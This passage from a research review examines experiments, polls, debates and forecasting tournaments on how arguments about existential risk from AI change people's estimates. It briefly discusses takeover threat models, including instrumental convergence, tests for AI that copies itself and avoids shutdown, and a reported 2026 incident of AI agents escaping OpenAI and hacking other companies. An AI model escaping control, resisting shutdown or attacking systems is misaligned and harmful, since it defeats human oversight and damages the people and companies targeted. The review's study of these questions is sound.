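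These effects are much larger than those in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an earlier experiment that used single sentences. Of the Americans who read that AI "could spell the end of humanity", 55 percent supported developing it, compared with 59 percent of those who read a positive sentence and 58 percent of those who read neither. Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference.

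The Georgia State results may not show that longer texts persuade more, because the team asked about the same topics its articles had covered. People who have just read that AI will damage education may repeat this when asked about education. The team also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that could not apply to the control group, which had no article to read. The final groups were 1,330 people in the control group, 829 for the positive article and 877 for the negative one. If the groups started out equal, about a third of the people assigned an article were missing from the final sample, and those who remained may have been more attentive and easier to persuade. Alternatively, the team may have planned a larger control group from the start.

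The team surveyed people immediately after the article but not again later, so nobody knows whether the effects lasted. The negative article was mostly about errors, surveillance and unfeeling robots, not human extinction. The experiment therefore shows that framing affects public opinion of AI, but not how people respond to the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Ten arguments and a control about music

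In 2024, AI Impacts, a research group best known for surveying AI researchers, tested arguments for existential risk from AI. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the group's four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Each person gave a p(doom), read one short argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then gave a p(doom) again.

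Ten of the texts gave real arguments. The "second species" argument, for example, is that humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so an AI with even greater abilities would dominate humans. An eleventh text served as a control. It began with the same introduction to an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

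In the main round, 65 percent of people gave the same p(doom) twice, 20 percent raised it and 15 percent lowered it. The average rise for the real arguments was about 1.3 percentage points. These results are weak evidence of any effect. With 500 people, about 100 raised their p(doom) and 75 lowered it, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 7 percent of the time if everyone who changed their answer had been equally likely to raise or lower it.

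The music text makes the result look even weaker. Participants found it the third most compelling of the eleven, and two of the real arguments did less to raise p(doom). One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but lowered their p(doom) from 26 percent to zero. AI Impacts found many such answers hard to interpret unless the changes were mostly noise.

Arguments about familiar human processes getting out of hand raised p(doom) most. They included the arguments that people empowered by AI may want things others would find catastrophic, that AI will help people make dangerous technologies, and that events will move too fast for people to control. Arguments about AI as a new and hostile agent came next. The argument that developers don't understand how their systems work was among the weakest, although Yudkowsky and Soares begin their case with it. But each argument had only about 45 readers,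 so this order might well change in another poll. A book can also use an argument that is weak on its own as one step in a longer explanation.

### Why expert opinion may have backfired

The argument from expert opinion came last, which surprised AI Impacts because campaigners use it so often. The argument is that the people best placed to judge the danger put a substantial probability on human extinction or a similar disempowerment. AI Impacts gives example figures from 0.4 to 5 percent on its wiki.

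Before reading any argument, poll participants gave an average p(doom) of 24 percent and a median of 11 percent. A commenter on the results doubted that people really believed such high figures, since the world would look very different if the typical person expected a one in nine chance of extinction. If people give a high number without much thought and then read that experts say 5 percent, they may move toward the experts' number, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

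If everyone moved halfway to 5 percent, a person who started at 11 percent would go down to 8, and a person who started at 1 percent would go up to 3. Since more than half of the participants started above 5 percent, the argument would lower more answers than it raised, even though it was meant to alarm people.

Moving toward the experts' figure can be reasonable, because people who know little about AI have good reason to worry less when they learn that specialists are less worried than they are. An experiment could distinguish this from anchoring by showing some people the 5 percent as an expert estimate and others the same number in an unrelated sentence. If only the first group moved toward 5 percent, they would be deferring to expertise.

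The same explanation suggests that campaigners should be careful about which experts they quote. Hinton's "10 to 20 percent", which Sanders put in his draft bill, is close to the public's answers, so quoting it would lower fewer of them. The extinction statement avoids the problem because it lists famous names and gives no probability.

### Counterarguments

In the early polls, AI Impacts listed brief counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. AI Impacts found this so confusing that it removed the counterarguments from two later rounds, and answers then rose slightly on average.

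If the 28 people who moved had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would happen about once in 80 tries. However, AI Impacts compared different rounds, not randomly assigned groups within one round, so something else may also have changed. The sample of 40 people was also small.

The counterarguments were not especially strong. One counterargument to the second species argument was that elephants are far more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. Another was that powerful countries often control weaker ones without wiping them out. A commenter on the wiki page thought the counterarguments were consistently bad and offered better ones, including that current language models already understand human motives quite well. If even weak objections outweighed the arguments, participants may have been responding mostly to the fact that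 objections existed, since someone who has never thought about a subject might reasonably take a list of objections as evidence that it is in dispute.

Another commenter proposed adding a reply to each counterargument. The Harvard event came close to testing this, because Soares was there to answer Kestin's objections, and Kestin and Soares found that estimates still rose on average. The audience and length were so different that the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that objections have less effect when someone answers them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer many objections in their book and its online supplement, but a reader who later comes across a critical review may have nobody to answer any new objections it raises.

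### Buttons, sliders and text boxes

Participants gave their p(doom) by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range such as 5 to 25 percent. People who used sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice. Someone who chose 30 percent the first time and 33 percent the second may not have changed their mind.

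Such slips would inflate any count that includes only people who moved up, like the Existential Risk Observatory's.

AI Impacts was surprised that people who used buttons changed their answers about as often as people who typed a number. Buttons would be expected to hide small changes, as the ranges at Harvard did.

Buttons also produced much lower estimates before people had read anything. One button was for under 1 percent and another was for 1 to 5 percent. Nathan Young, who ran the polls with AI Impacts, suggests that these options made low answers seem more acceptable. At Harvard, the lowest of the seven ranges was under 5 percent. Differences in answer format may therefore explain some of the gap between surveys' p(doom) estimates.

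### Longer readings in 2026

For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans through Prolific between January and May 2026 and paid each $16.50. Participants answered questions, read excerpts from three articles, took a comprehension test after each, and answered more questions. The task took 38 minutes on average. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than 7 of the 9 test questions right, so they know the rest had read the texts.

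One group read what the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet, with articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms from AI. Among the 97 people whose answers counted, views of AI's effect on society became clearly more negative. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was about 147,000 in favor of a change over no change. A value that high means that a change almost certainly happened, but it could still be a modest one.

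The readers also seemed less confident that testing can make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of about 37. This result is less secure because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. If the later questions tended to get more pessimistic answers, confidence would have appeared to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. The question about AI's effect on society did not have this flaw because it was the same both times.

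The result was inconclusive for loss of human control, the belief closest to existential risk. The questions asked before and after the reading again differed, and 97 people may have been too few to detect a small shift. Reading articles about catastrophe made people like AI less, but did not clearly make them more likely to expect humans to lose control of it.

The other 718 people read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems. Half of these texts described AI in human terms, such as "how they think", and half did not. The wording made little or no difference to people's opinions. Yudkowsky and Soares often write that an AI "wants" things, which irritated cipher, but the experiment suggests that such wording matters less than what a text claims, at least after one reading. Hou and colleagues could also have used the neutral groups as a control group for the Doomsday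 packet, but they compared the packet readers' answers only with those readers' earlier ones.

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) compared risk and progress framing in Germany, using an article for 862 people and a chatbot conversation for 868. It mainly examined how people judge AI as a source of scientific information, and the effects were modest in both formats.

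Who delivers a message about AI may matter less than campaigners hope. In an online experiment about AI's environmental effects, positive and negative messages shifted support for regulation, but whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them made hardly any difference. People might care more about the messenger when the claim is about extinction, because that is a stranger claim.

### Chatbots that argue for the danger

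Unlike a headline, a conversation can address a person's specific doubts. In 2025 a LessWrong user introduced a chatbot built to do this in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*. "X-risk-pilling" is slang for convincing people of existential risk. Visitors enter their age, profession and objections, and the chatbot replies with arguments that AI is likely to kill everyone. Its creator judged about a third of its replies "basically perfect".

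The evidence that the chatbot persuades people is poor. Visitors can rate a reply from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning that it completely changed their mind. As in Wilson's survey, people judge their own change, and there is no control group. Some visitors gave 0 because they already agreed. Some AI safety researchers gave positive ratings, which the creator found suspicious because they should have had little to change their minds about. The creator was most concerned that people who rate a reply may not represent everyone who uses the chatbot.

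One visitor told the chatbot that humanity was playing Russian roulette with five of six chambers loaded, and that this was still a very dumb idea. The chatbot kept trying to prove that all six were loaded. The visitor already wanted AI development to stop, so they were arguing about how certain disaster was. The same certainty had also put off several reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

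Researchers have better methods for testing whether chatbots change people's opinions on other subjects. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that talking to an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the effect lasted at least two months. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes follow-up experiments that change one part of the conversation at a time. Some participants get one tailored message instead of a dialogue, others learn beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds, and a control group chats with it about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

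The control conversation guards against regression to the mean, the tendency of people who give an extreme answer once to give a less extreme one the next time, even if nothing has happened in between. Someone who carelessly types 1 percent for p(doom) may type 5 percent an hour later. In a study that recruited only skeptics, without a control conversation, such increases would look like an effect of the chatbot.

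Effects last longer on some subjects than on others. In one experiment with 811 people, a chatbot moved participants toward more moderate views on American support for Ukraine, and researchers could still detect the change a month later in a survey whose connection to the experiment they had disguised. In another, conversations increased support for transgender rights, but some of the effect had faded after a week. No experiment on existential risk from AI seems to have included both a control conversation and a later survey.

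### From five headlines to a book

Hoes and Gilardi's participants did not choose to read about extinction, and many would never have bought a book about it. The headline experiments are therefore better evidence than reviews or the Harvard survey of how the general public reacts to the bare claim that AI might be catastrophic. The control group also rules out news events as the cause of the change in opinion.

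We can't estimate a book's effect by scaling up this result. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has hundreds of times as many words as five headlines, but 0.25 points can't grow hundreds of times on a scale that spans only four points. A book's effect might not be larger at all. Readers mainly learn from headlines that serious people are worried, whereas a book gives them reasons they can examine and reject. An experiment that stopped after a page of argument would have missed the shift in a reader like cipher, who changed position only after finishing the book.

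Nearly all these experiments also ended within an hour, whereas people read a book over days or weeks, discuss it and come across its critics. Even *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which assigned readings to AI experts, used only brief passages.

A randomized test of a whole book would need a very large sample, because most people who were sent a copy wouldn't read it. Suppose researchers send the book to a random half of a sample, one recipient in five reads it, and reading it raises p(doom) by 7 points. The recipients' average then rises by only 1.4 points. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 10,000 people, 5,000 in each half, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this. Hoes and Gilardi recruited roughly that many for all three of their experiments combined.

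Recruiting people who already want the book and making a random half of them wait for it would be far cheaper. If four in five of the other half read it straight away, the average difference between the halves would be 5.6 points, and about 310 people in each half would be enough. The result would apply only to people who want to read such a book, but those are the people a book reaches.

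## Experiments and structured debates with experts

AI experts are harder to study than the general public because there are fewer of them, they ignore most survey invitations, and many heard the arguments about AI risk years ago. Researchers have given them a page to read, interviewed them one at a time, and paid them to debate for months with people who disagree.

### A five-minute reading

Severin Field ran a randomized experiment for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, published in January 2025. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10 percent, or 111 people, participated. Two-thirds were academics, and about one in ten worked on AI safety.

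Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. They then spent up to five minutes on a randomly assigned text and rated the statements again. There were four texts:

- a passage by Russell summarizing the fear that advanced AI will not do what people want
- an excerpt from "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by the computer scientist Bill Joy, which is mostly about the dangers of other technologies
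- an excerpt from "Situational Awareness" by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which describes a dramatic near future
- a WIRED article about a way to block malicious uses of AI, which did not mention extinction and served as the control

Concern rose slightly after the readings, but Field found no statistically significant effect. Participants rated Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing. Some complained that their text relied on extrapolating from past data. One wrote that the same reasoning, applied to computer chips, would predict transistors smaller than physics allows.

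Field concludes that experts hold robust worldviews, and suggests that they may become defensive or find it hard to change their beliefs. But his experiment was too small to show this. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. The standard deviation of their answers was near 1.2 points, so the difference between two groups' averages has a standard error of

1.2 × √(1/22 + 1/22) ≈ 0.36

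To have an 80 percent chance of being detected here, an effect would have to be about 1.0 point, or 2.8 times the standard error. A five-minute text would have had to move the average reader from "neutral" to "agree". The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's February experiment moved the public by 0.28 points on a scale of the same length. Detecting an effect that small would take about 290 people per group.

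Because Field asked the same people twice, he could gain precision by comparing how much each person changed. If the answers before and after had a correlation of 0.8, comparing two groups of 22 could reliably detect a difference of about 0.64 points. Combining the three warning groups and comparing them with the control group would lower that to about 0.5, still nearly twice the effect of the headlines. Some answers also had little room to rise, since 77 percent of participants already agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experiment makes a very large effect unlikely, but if experts are as persuadable as the public, Field would probably have missed it.

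### Does ignorance cause doubt?

Field also asked participants how well they knew certain terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that most goals give an AI a reason to seek the same few things, such as survival and resources. Russell's coffee-fetching robot is an example. Of those surveyed, 63 percent had never heard the term or had only heard of it. (The paper's abstract says that just 21 percent had heard of it, but 21 percent is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well.)

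People who knew the term were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that much of experts' skepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. If he is right, campaigners should start by explaining the basic concepts.

The link is weak, though. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Familiarity was almost unrelated to whether people thought AI researchers should be concerned, with a correlation of 0.09. The clearest difference involved another term, "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew the term well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the others.

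Worry about AI could also lead people to become familiar with the terms, since those who worry have a reason to read about it and those who find the idea silly may never learn its vocabulary. People who choose to work on AI safety are an extreme case, because they know the terms and are much more worried than their colleagues. They averaged 1.57 on the statement that the risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27. If they also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points higher than other participants did on a five-step scale, this small group alone would produce a correlation of between about −0.15 and −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else.

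Experts can also be familiar with an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of the participants agreed that advanced AI will develop a drive for self-preservation, so some of them accept a main part of instrumental convergence without knowing its name. Experts don't know all the jargon of ordinary machine learning either. For example, 41 percent barely knew "Markov random fields", a type of statistical model.

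LeCun knows the arguments and remains unconvinced, but he is only one person. A better test of the ignorance theory is to explain the arguments to many doubters and see whether they change their minds.

### Interviews with about 100 researchers

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them picked at random from authors at two leading conferences. In each interview, Gates presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked for a reaction. Field later used 42 of the transcripts to find the most common objections, and turned nine of those objections into the statements in his survey.

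When Gates contacted the researchers again months later, about half said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and about 15 percent said it had led them to do something new in their work.

These results are more encouraging than Field's, but Gates had no control group. Gates also asked the researchers to judge their own change, a kind of question that Graham and Coppock found unreliable. The finding that 15 percent reported a new action is more informative, because most people can remember whether they did something more easily than what they used to believe.

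Answering each researcher's objections takes preparation. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates (2022) advises anyone continuing the project to be friendly and to know the arguments as thoroughly as possible, and admits that the interviews exposed gaps in Gates's own understanding.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions, gave participants much longer in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts on various threats to humanity and 80 "superforecasters", people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier contests.

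The participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, joined teams that mixed the two, and finally read the reasoning of another team. FRI offered prizes for accurate forecasts and for explanations that helped other people forecast better. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so for distant questions FRI rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the others would say.

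In a forecasting tournament, the typical AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the typical superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The experts put the chance of a lesser catastrophe, one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, at 12 percent, and the superforecasters put it at about 2 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views. An earlier paper on the tournament, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), calls it a scientific puzzle that people with an incentive to persuade each other exchanged millions of words and did not converge.

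Some participants blamed the tournament itself. One superforecaster complained about having to spread their attention over too many of its 59 main questions, and thought the discussions yielded little after the first couple of weeks. Another participant recalled someone giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Scott Alexander, writing about the results in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a few months of discussing them alongside a dozen other topics was not enough to absorb them.

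Very small probabilities are also hard to interpret. When FRI asked members of the public about human extinction, their median answer was 5 percent with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another. Forecasters are more used to such numbers, but a superforecaster's 0.38 percent may still depend partly on the question's wording.

### Eight weeks on one question

In April and May 2023, FRI followed the tournament with a smaller, more intensive adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree to describe each other's views fairly and to identify evidence that would change their minds. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts. All 11 skeptics had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and had explained their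 reasons well. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

Before the project began, the skeptics read a long series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century might be the most important in history. Participants then debated on a private forum and had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side every two weeks. The skeptics could also question AI risk specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. FRI paid participants for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

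All 22 estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the beginning and at the end.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

The skeptics' median estimate rose slightly but their mean fell, so it is unclear whether they moved toward the concerned group. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they had become more hopeful because governments and the public were starting to respond to AI risk after GPT-4 came out, so the drop may not mean that the skeptics had the better arguments. Only one of the six gave a reason that sounds like it came from the debate, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out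 after humans appeared.

One participant's p(doom) fell from 60 to 30 percent, partly because leading figures had just issued a public statement. This was probably the extinction statement, which came out the day before the project ended. A warning can therefore lower p(doom) among people who are already worried, if they see that others are finally listening. Someone who judged the statement only by whether it raised readers' p(doom) would count this person as evidence that it had failed.

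The estimates also depend on how catastrophe is defined. Rosenberg and colleagues counted extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. They did not count a future in which billions of people live permanently under the control of AI, which existential risk also covers. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they came to think this kind of AI takeover was more likely and a catastrophe less likely, so they may have been just as worried as before.

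### Searching for evidence that would settle it

The two groups spent much of the eight weeks looking for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. They came up with about 250 ideas, and FRI turned 33 of the best into forecasting questions.

A crux is useful if its answer would change people's minds a lot and if they don't already know what the answer will be. Suppose a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance of some reassuring discovery by 2030, which would lower her estimate to 6.2 percent. Without the discovery, she would raise it to 29.7 percent. The average of these, weighted by how likely each is, equals her present estimate:

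0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 ≈ 25

If the average were different, she would already have a reason to change her mind. The same rule limits how far the skeptics could expect to move. Someone at 0.1 percent can't consistently believe they have more than a 10 percent chance of reaching 1 percent, because 10 percent of 1 percent is already their whole estimate.

One of the best questions was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Skeptics would become more worried if this happened, and the concerned group would be reassured if it didn't. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Questions about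 the economy over the next few years were even less useful.

The skeptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would persuade them more than theory. The AI agents that escaped from OpenAI and hacked other companies in 2026 are closer to such a demonstration than anything the skeptics had seen in 2023. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether this kind of evidence persuades them as they said it would.

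### What they disagreed about

The two groups agreed more than their estimates suggest. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median probability was 90 percent among the skeptics and 88 percent among the concerned group. The skeptics saw a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy over the next thousand years, compared with 40 percent for the concerned group.

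The two groups disagreed most about timing. The concerned group's median date for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics expected many mental and physical tasks to still need people long after AI could do most such tasks.

The two groups also disagreed about how hard it would be to kill everyone. The skeptics pointed out that many people live in remote places and that an AI might have no reason to hunt them down. This explains only part of the gap, because when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the medians were still 1 percent for the skeptics and 32 percent for the concerned group.

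The two groups disagreed because they had different ideas of what normally happens. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so they wanted strong evidence before predicting that it would suddenly end. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. The skeptics thought many things would have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct, while some of the concerned participants thought many things would have to go right for it to survive.

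Some people with low estimates still took the risk seriously. One skeptic said that "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1 percent chance of AI killing most people called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance. A campaigner might therefore win their support for regulation without changing their estimates.

### Why so little movement?

Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation for the disagreement. At the end of the project, each side could list the other's main arguments in terms close to the other's own. The skeptics had also spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, which counts against the idea that doubt comes mostly from ignorance. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noticed that the skeptics' summary omitted the point that survival requires many things to go right. Some participants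 also still felt that the other side misunderstood them.

The choice of participants is a more likely explanation. FRI wanted people who disagreed strongly and could defend their views, and such people have usually heard the main objections already. The self-described experts in the Harvard audience barely changed their views either, probably for the same reason. Anyone easily persuaded by the arguments would have changed their mind before FRI could recruit them as a skeptic. The project therefore shows that argument does little to change settled views, but not how the average AI researcher would respond to 80 hours of it.

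Each group acted as though the other's estimate was almost uninformative, although even people with settled views might be expected to respect each other's judgment. If the groups had given each other equal weight and averaged their starting medians, both would have ended near 12.5 percent. Averaging the odds on a logarithmic scale, which is better suited to very small probabilities, would have brought both to about 1.8 percent. With either method, at least one group would have had to change its estimate substantially.

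The skeptics argued that long chains of reasoning about the future have often turned out wrong, even when each step seemed plausible. Another commenter argued that if a complicated argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is strong evidence against it. He added that people who work on AI safety have more at stake than superforecasters, because being right would make them among the most important people in history.

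The concerned group can reply that forecasters earned their records on a different kind of question. In one large forecasting contest, questions covered events such as elections and wars and stayed open for an average of 214 days. Nobody knows whether skill at such questions carries over to predicting new technology in 2100. Another commenter pointed out that anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory, while a doubter can say that it has never happened. The concerned group's long arguments may therefore reflect the position they had to defend rather than a general weakness for theory.

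Karger and colleagues offer a psychological explanation. Forecasters can be wrong about 2100 without ever being embarrassed, unlike someone who predicts next year's inflation, so they may look mainly for evidence that supports what they already think. The study found that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and that they overestimated how worried other participants were. Both findings fit the explanation, but the second is better evidence of bias, because someone who thinks the danger will arrive with much more capable systems would also make normal short-term forecasts and extreme long-term ones.

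Social influence may matter too. In both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether participants' own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would assume that their peers had learned something important. If so, persuading one respected member of a group may change more minds than giving everyone in it the same argument.

Debates about AI may not be unusual in how often they change people's beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what scholars in various fields said about their own adversarial collaborations. About 34 percent reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Many in this last group had refined their theories without giving them up.

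The choice of participants and their different starting assumptions have the most support among these explanations. Eight weeks of debate produced many arguments but little new evidence about what AI would do, and participants who explained a large change in their views mostly cited events outside the project. Similarly, Bengio says he did not change his work in response to Russell's argument until he saw ChatGPT.

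### When the first answers came in

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 detailed questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four measures.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
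|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four results were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' view of AI progress. The real ratio is much lower because the same improvements in language models contributed to all four. Still, the skeptics' belief that the world usually changes slowly made their forecasts on these questions less accurate.

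That does not show that the experts were right about extinction. An AI can be good at mathematics without having the goal of harming anyone. Over all 38 questions, the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters, and they were further off on some, such as the cost of clean hydrogen. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so a doubter who wants to defer to the best forecasters still can't tell which side to agree with. Many of the remaining questions will have answers in 2030.

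FRI has since asked experts about more specific disagreements. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey, run with FRI, in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted what would happen if AI systems could do AI research themselves. Their predictions are relevant to whether researchers would have time to learn from weaker systems. Several reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* thought the book's argument was incomplete on this point.

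FRI also set up a panel of experts whom it surveys repeatedly. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave a 23 percent chance to very rapid AI progress by 2030, with AI compressing years of research into days or weeks, and a 28 percent chance to slow progress. One commenter who checked the full report disputes that summary. Repeated surveys can show when experts change their minds, but they can't easily show why, because FRI has no comparison group of experts who haven't seen the news.

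## Tests of which warnings people say would move them to act

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages warning about AI, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions each. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and people picked the most and least compelling. They were told to consider what would make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a local representative.

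Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, but they came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second to last in some other groups. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes them as last "across all demographics".

The four authors work for an AI campaign group (the Seismic Foundation), a campaign agency (Blue State) and a think tank (the Centre for Future Generations). They have some stake in the result, since it supports the strategy they recommend. But they are not hostile to warnings of extinction, which they say moved them to act.

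### How a MaxDiff score works

In this MaxDiff test, each person saw 15 sets of four messages, so each of the 18 messages came up about 3.3 times. A simple score for a message is the number of times people picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times they saw it.

Suppose a respondent sees a message about jobs three times, and picks it as best twice and never as worst. The message scores (2 − 0)/3, or about +0.67. If she sees a message about extinction four times, and picks it as best once and as worst twice, it scores (1 − 2)/4, or −0.25. A message scores zero if people pick it as best and as worst equally often.

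Dana might have given both messages 5 out of 5 on an ordinary rating scale, but MaxDiff makes her choose between them. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the whole sample, so the gaps between messages are unlikely to be due to chance in who took part.

The choice of messages is a bigger problem, because one bad message can lower the average of a theme that has only three. For example, people disliked the mental health message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", and without it that theme's average would have risen to about zero. Three different messages about extinction might also have scored better. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only a few of the possible messages, though they found that the theme mattered more than the style.

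### What last place means

Respondents pick one "best" and one "worst" in each question, so some theme has to come last even if all six would move people to act. MaxDiff could give the same ranking if a message about jobs would get 30 percent of people to sign a petition and one about extinction would get 25 percent, or if the figures were 2 percent and zero. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", but their test can show only that people found it less compelling than the other five.

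People in the study only predicted their own behavior, and none of them signed a petition or contacted a representative. The team's focus groups are a reason to doubt those predictions. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

An average score is also a poor measure of how small minorities respond. The 100,000 people whom Yudkowsky and Soares want at a rally are about one American adult in 2,700, so a sample of 1,063 would probably not include any of them. A message could therefore fail to move most people and still draw enough for the rally, although a senator seeking re-election may care more about how most voters respond.

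The policies people would act for also matter. For *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research asked voters how the government should protect people from losing their jobs to AI. Fifty-four percent wanted it to make sure there were new jobs, and 17 percent wanted it to give people money. Neither policy would stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will lead to safety tests, audits and liability rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe, but they admit that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots.

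Their other evidence comes from Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the extinction statement came out, but stayed rare. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches for "AI suicide" after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. The team takes this as a sign that a concrete tragedy moves people more than a warning does. Google Trends plots searches relative to the highest point on the chart, so one large spike makes everything else look flat. The team calls the search data illustrative but limited.

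### Do people avoid thoughts of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. They took all three from research on other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the reasons apply to warnings about AI.

The first is terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend the worldview they already have. In a typical experiment, some people write about their own death and others write about something neutral, such as watching television. After a short distraction, everyone rates something related to their values, such as an essay that criticizes their country. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will judge the critic more harshly.

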